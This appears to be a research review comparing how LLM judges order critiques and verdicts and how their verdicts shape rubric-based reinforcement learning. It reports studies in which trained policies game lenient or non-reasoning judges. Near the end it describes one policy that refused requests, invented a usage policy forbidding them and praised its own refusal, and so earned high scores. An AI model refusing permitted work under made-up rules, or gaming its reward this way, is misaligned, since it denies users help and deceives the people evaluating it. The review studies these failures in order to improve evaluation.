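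A model may be less likely to change an answer it identifies as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, the model received advice, supposedly from another model, and gave a final answer. The researchers either left its first answer in the transcript or replaced it with "xx".

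| Second turn | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. It wasn't simply copying, because it often corrected a wrong answer in an easier test, where it had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong number, Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time. A judge might well keep a doubtful verdict but abandon one that is plainly wrong.

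This bias shrank greatly when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model (Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones). This is hard to reconcile with the anchoring experiment, where most judges moved towards the prior score even though they weren't told it was their own. Perhaps judges treat a failing score from any source as evidence about the text, but give little weight to another model's guess at a latitude.

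A judge might revise its first verdict more readily if that verdict is attributed to another judge, but the revised verdict wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models explicitly flagged errors more often when researchers changed the stated author of those errors. However, none of the eight comparisons showed a significant change in how often the final answer was right. Each comparison had only 30 paired trials, so it could easily have missed a gain of 10 percentage points.

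### Asking judges to reconsider

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* provides the most direct test of a judge revising its own work. After its first judgement, the same model received the original task and its full output, with instructions to correct any errors in the explanation or the verdict. Nearly all combinations of model and prompt did worse after this step. The requested format had put the explanation before the verdict, so the first critique could already have influenced the first verdict.

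Other evidence suggests that judges change their verdicts mostly when someone argues against them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compare 100 pairs of responses at temperature 0. The judges almost never changed a verdict when given the same prompt again or a neutral request to reconsider. When the researchers argued for the other response, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 64% of the reversals were harmful. Claims that experts disagreed were more effective than reasoned arguments.

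In a second version, the researchers chose which response to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of verdicts but didn't move towards the favoured response overall. If the neutral request changed almost nothing, as in the main experiment, the judges must have reversed their verdicts about equally often whether the argument supported or opposed them. They may have treated any challenge as a cue to switch. That would fit the Reveal-After results, where judges without locked evidence changed most of their verdicts after a second request with new labels.

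A judge may respond more to being challenged than to what the critique says. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that in ordinary conversation, models often defer to a user who disputes their answer in the next turn. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when its first answer was hidden, and twice as much as justified when the answer was visible. A critique written by the judge itself may carry less weight than a user's objection, but neither study tested this.

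Dutta and Moharir also found that judges often gave very different reasons after a reversal, and interpret this as a sign of rationalisation. This is weak evidence, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also give different reasons.

### Holding back the verdict until the second look

A second look can help if the judge has first identified what to look for. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model (a judge whose verdicts serve as training rewards) to compare two responses in two turns. In the first turn, it picks one to three criteria that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or safety, and lists possible problems with each response. In the second turn, it rereads the responses in light of those problems and picks the better one.

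The judge gives no verdict in the first turn, so it has none to anchor on or defend in the second. This is critique-first judging in two steps, and its success doesn't show that a critique can change a verdict the judge has already given.

Jiao and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler versions. The figures are average accuracy over three benchmarks:

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
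|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Both steps in a single turn | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Two turns with a general instruction to re-evaluate | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| First turn only | 80.0% | 81.7% |

The general second look did slightly worse than a single turn at both sizes, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the gain. But the differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them. Accuracy on all three benchmarks peaked at two turns and fell with three or four, perhaps because the model started to find errors that weren't there.

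Acting on poor criticism can do more harm than good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models edited their responses to address reports from a judge that hadn't seen information it needed. In one run, the edits fixed 28 constraint violations and introduced 66 new ones. These edits changed responses rather than verdicts, but a judge that revises its verdict based on a mistaken critique faces the same risk.

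Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding the first turn for its own contribution, which they measured by comparing the final reward with and without that turn. This made training unstable, partly because the signal was infrequent. The final reward depended mainly on whether the verdict was right, and the written analysis probably changed that on only a minority of items.

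## What happens when a verdict-first judge supplies training rewards?

A small judge can train a better model when it states its verdict before its critique, but this advantage may not extend to stronger judges. Zhang and colleagues seem to have made the only direct comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, verdict-first training gave the highest average score in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the order made almost no difference on average. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's critique misleads its verdict, but their results only partly fit that explanation.

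### From verdicts to a training signal

The reward here is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marks true, as defined in the first section. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which supplied the training data for Zhang and colleagues' experiment, uses a reward of this kind. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained on similar verdicts, with weights from −10 for serious faults to 10 for important merits.

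The model in training is called the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to one question and compares their rewards. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of response *i*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the policy writes four responses:

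| Response | Weights of criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 and 2 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| B | 5 and 3 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| C | 5 and 3 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| D | 2 | 0.2 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3. If the judge wrongly marked every criterion true, all four rewards would equal the mean of 1.0, and the group would provide no training signal, although D is much worse than A. If the judge made the smaller mistake of crediting B and C with the third criterion, training would still steer the policy away from D but would not favor A over B.

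Some judging errors don't harm training. If the rubric had a fourth criterion that all four responses met, and the judge wrongly marked all four as failing it, every reward would fall by the same amount and the advantages would not change. A judge's accuracy therefore only imperfectly predicts how well it trains a policy.

Zhang and colleagues measure ties in two ways. The first is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. The second is the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. The example group wouldn't count toward the second measure, because its two lower-scoring responses still provide a signal.

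### The experiment

The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, sampling eight responses to each question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, assessed one criterion per call in one of three formats: critique-first, verdict-only or verdict-first.

They trained separate policies for medicine and science, using 17,011 questions from RaR-Medicine and 16,365 from RaR-Science. They then tested each policy on 500 held-out questions from its own dataset and on an outside benchmark (HealthBench for medicine, ResearchQA for science). GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that was not used in training, graded the answers against their rubrics.

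Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 settings. These are the average scores with the 3-billion-parameter judge, with standard deviations over repeated runs:

| Policy | Test | Critique-first | Verdict-only | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HealthBench | 0.140 ± 0.006 | 0.149 ± 0.007 | 0.153 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Medicine | 0.266 ± 0.004 | 0.257 ± 0.012 | 0.275 ± 0.009 |
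| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ResearchQA | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.398 ± 0.019 | 0.414 ± 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Science | 0.302 ± 0.003 | 0.340 ± 0.004 | 0.346 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.254 ± 0.003 | 0.261 ± 0.010 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Medicine | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.324 ± 0.014 | 0.324 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.553 ± 0.005 | 0.572 ± 0.006 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Science | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.516 ± 0.003 | 0.528 ± 0.003 |

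And these are the scores with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge:

| Policy | Test | Critique-first | Verdict-only | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HealthBench | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.156 ± 0.004 | 0.160 ± 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Medicine | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.285 ± 0.002 | 0.282 ± 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ResearchQA | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.367 ± 0.006 | 0.366 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.332 ± 0.004 | 0.334 ± 0.002 |
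| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.262 ± 0.004 | 0.261 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Medicine | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.323 ± 0.010 | 0.325 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.561 ± 0.007 | 0.571 ± 0.014 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Science | 0.522 ± 0.007 | 0.515 ± 0.002 | 0.521 ± 0.009 |

Verdict-first had the highest average in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties. It led or tied in all eight settings with the smaller judge but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

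The two judges differ even more in the size of the gaps. Verdict-first beat critique-first by an average of 0.018 with the smaller judge and 0.0005 with GPT-OSS-20B. As a rough test, we can count the gaps that are larger than the standard deviations of the two results added together. With the smaller judge, five of the eight gaps are, and all five favour verdict-first. With GPT-OSS-20B, only one is (ResearchQA with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy), and it favours critique-first.

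The 16 settings are also less independent than they look, because each trained policy appears in two of them, once per test. Almost 60% of the smaller judge's total gain comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on science. The average gain in the other six settings is 0.010.

### A larger policy

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the policy and the judge:

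| Test | Critique-first | Verdict-only | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.314 | 0.310 | 0.318 |
| RaR-Medicine | 0.533 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| ResearchQA | 0.575 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| RaR-Science | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.578 |

They conclude that verdict-first "remains generally preferable", since it beat critique-first on three of the four tests. But its leads on those three were only 0.001, 0.004 and 0.009, while on RaR-Medicine it came last, 0.035 behind critique-first. Averaged over the four tests, critique-first was ahead by 0.005. Each score is the highest from any checkpoint and is reported without a standard deviation, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise. Differences of this size don't favour either order.

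### Were the verdicts better?

To assess the verdicts directly, the researchers compared them with the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Verdict-first had the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of two policies, two judges and two domains. It had a higher true positive rate than critique-first but a lower true negative rate. A positive is a verdict that raises the reward, so verdict-first judges gave more credit both where the response deserved it and where it didn't.

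A more generous judge can be more accurate simply because most responses deserve credit. Suppose one judge is right on 80% of the responses that deserve credit and 80% of those that don't, while a more generous judge is right on 90% and 65% respectively. If 70% of responses deserve credit, the generous judge is more accurate, at 82.5% against 80%. If only 40% do, the generous judge is less accurate, at 75% against 80%.

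Which judges were most stable depended on how stability was measured. Verdict-only judges agreed with themselves most often when the researchers repeated the same call. In seven of eight settings, verdict-first judges were the most likely to keep the same verdict when the decision rule changed. The researchers tested this by comparing verdicts under three prompts: the original, one with an added instruction to count only evidence directly observable in the response, and one with an added instruction that also allowed reasonable inference. A judge that barely responds to instructions would also do well on this test, so it doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

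Critique–verdict consistency was higher for verdict-first than for critique-first judges in seven of eight settings, even though the auditor's stricter rule for "true" verdicts probably made the test harder for verdict-first judges. We would expect higher consistency whether the critiques explained the verdicts or rationalised them. The critique doesn't count towards the reward, so better consistency can't have improved the policies directly.

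Better verdicts may not improve them much either. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a response met a criterion from a Qwen3 model's internal activations. This kind of judge gives a verdict without writing any text. On fixed science responses, accuracy (measured by macro-F1, which weights the two labels equally) rose with the size of the Qwen3 model, but as training judges the larger models did worse:

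| Size of judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave more rewards near the limit of the scale, leaving smaller differences within each group. That explanation doesn't work for Zhang and colleagues' smaller judge. Its verdict-first rewards had more ties than its critique-first rewards in all four combinations of policy and domain, yet the policies trained on the verdict-first rewards scored higher. With the Qwen3-1.7B policy in medicine, for example, 45.5% of pairs tied under verdict-first rewards, compared with 38.0% under critique-first rewards, and 14.2% of groups had uniform rewards, compared with 8.4%.

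When GPT-OSS-20B was the verdict-only judge for Qwen3-1.7B in medicine, it gave every response the same score in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% for critique-first. The policy still had the highest HealthBench score of the three, by a tiny margin. These tie rates come from the first 80 training steps of one run, so they may not represent the rest of the training.

### Did the critique mislead the judge?

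The verdict-only results test Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Like a verdict-first judge, a verdict-only judge decides without first writing a critique, so if misleading critiques were the only problem, removing the critique should help about as much as moving it to the end.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, removing the critique mostly helped. Under the smaller judge, verdict-only policies scored an average of 0.016 higher than critique-first ones, and verdict-first policies scored 0.027 higher. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, removing the critique brought no gain on average, while moving it to the end added 0.010. Something besides the absence of an earlier critique seems to have helped the verdict-first policies, but the difference may be noise, since only two of the eight gaps between verdict-first and verdict-only exceed the sum of their standard deviations.

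The accuracy results also don't fit this explanation well. If critiques misled the judge in both directions, moving them after the verdict should have reduced both kinds of error. Instead, the judge credited more good responses but caught fewer bad ones, which looks more like a lower threshold for answering "true". The explanation could still work in a modified form if writing a critique first made the judge look for faults and find some that weren't there.

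There is indirect evidence that misleading text can sway a weak judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B passed 57.8% of answers on a factual question set where only 23.2% were right, and it passed even more when it could see the reasoning that came with them. The critiques in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, came from the judge itself and, if they had any effect, made it stricter.

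As in the earlier break-even example, the important comparison is between the judge's accuracy with and without each kind of critique. Researchers could measure this by giving the small judge critiques from a stronger model before it decides. If the judge then trained better policies than it did when it gave its verdict first, poor critiques would be a more convincing explanation for the original gap.

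### Differences between the prompts

The two prompts differ in wording as well as order. Only the verdict-first prompt asks for a "brief justification", and that wording could itself shift the verdicts.

The examples are a bigger problem, because all three sample outputs in the default prompt put the explanation before the verdict. According to Zhang and colleagues, the verdict-first version changed only the required order. If the samples stayed in, the judge was told to give the verdict first but shown three examples that did the opposite. A small judge might well copy the examples, but the researchers don't report how often the outputs followed the requested order. Copying would make the two formats more alike, so it would probably hide an effect of order rather than create one.

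Field order also complicates their comparison of true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. Training on scores produced better policies in 10 of 16 settings, but the scoring template puts the score before the explanation, while the true-or-false template used in that comparison puts the critique first. When both templates put the verdict first, the result depends on the judge. True-or-false verdicts did better in all eight settings with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and scores did better in seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

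### Leniency and the choice of grader

Verdict-first judges gave more credit, so leniency itself might have helped the policies. A policy that rarely meets a criterion may learn faster if the judge rewards partial success. But other work suggests that lenient judges harm training, at least in long runs.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts against those of three frontier models. On science criteria, GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of cases and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%. For GPT-OSS-120B, these figures were 5.5% and 2.4%.

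The policies learned to exploit the weak judge. Of the medical criteria that it newly credited a policy with meeting, the share that all three frontier models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained by GPT-4o mini reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A short experiment could therefore miss the harm that a lenient judge does in longer training.

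Another concern is that the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, also helped set the reference labels and belongs to the same model family as one of the judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, it wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it, by 1.6 percentage points in medicine and 3.1 in science. A slightly generous judge might therefore agree with it more, but such a small imbalance is unlikely to explain much of the result.

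Even an accurate rubric score can fail to reflect a decline in quality. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Zhang and colleagues measured only rubric scores, so the verdict-first policies could have scored higher without giving better answers overall.

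### Did GPT-OSS-20B reason before its verdict?

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model. If it wrote a reasoning trace before each visible answer, it deliberated before giving its verdict in all three formats, which would explain why the order hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues say they disabled thinking mode for all models, but only when describing separate experiments, where judges guided policies that received no training. They don't say what setting they used for the judges that supplied training rewards.

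Disabling reasoning in the gpt-oss models isn't straightforward. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three reasoning levels (low, medium and high) and no way to turn reasoning off. Medium is the default, according to *Medmarks* (2026). When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) set the effort to "none", GPT-OSS-20B still wrote in its reasoning channel in all 1,000 outputs.

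GPT-OSS-20B probably reasoned before giving its verdicts in the training experiment, but it may have reasoned very little or not at all. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger GPT-OSS-120B often wrote no reasoning trace at low effort, with a median length of zero tokens. Users in a Hugging Face discussion, *How to turn off thinking mode*, also describe editing the model's prompt template so that it begins with an empty reasoning section.

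The two judges therefore differ in ability and probably also in reasoning, so the experiment can't show which difference made the order matter less. Running one judge with its reasoning trace on and off, in both orders, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability.

### What reasoning judges do in longer training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without a reasoning trace. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges predicted the score directly, like a verdict-only judge, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's traces. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

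Every policy trained with rewards from a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting that judge. The judge's scores rose, often to the maximum of 9, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policy eventually fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising, but with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge they still declined.

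This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a small judge did better without a critique before its verdict. But the kind of reasoning mattered a great deal in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Judges that learned to reason without copying GPT-OSS-120B's traces produced policies that exploited them, as the non-reasoning judges had. Short traces were also less effective:

| Reasoning effort (8-billion judge) | Average trace length | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
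|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. Policies trained with low-effort judges exploited them more severely than those trained with medium-effort judges, and high-effort judges gave the best results. A short critique from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model is probably more like the low-effort traces than like a thousand tokens modelled on a much stronger judge.

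A judge's agreement score on fixed responses again did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with a rubric scored 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but policies trained on its rewards still learned to exploit it.

The reasoning judges' success was largely the result of deception. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly, they found that the model consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

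The model it fooled, GPT-OSS-120B, is also the grader in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their policies probably didn't use a similar trick, because their scores stayed below 0.6 and the grader checked specific criteria. In Liu and colleagues' runs, scores rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Comparing verdict-first and critique-first judges over that many steps, and having people read a sample of the outputs, would show whether either order is easier to exploit.
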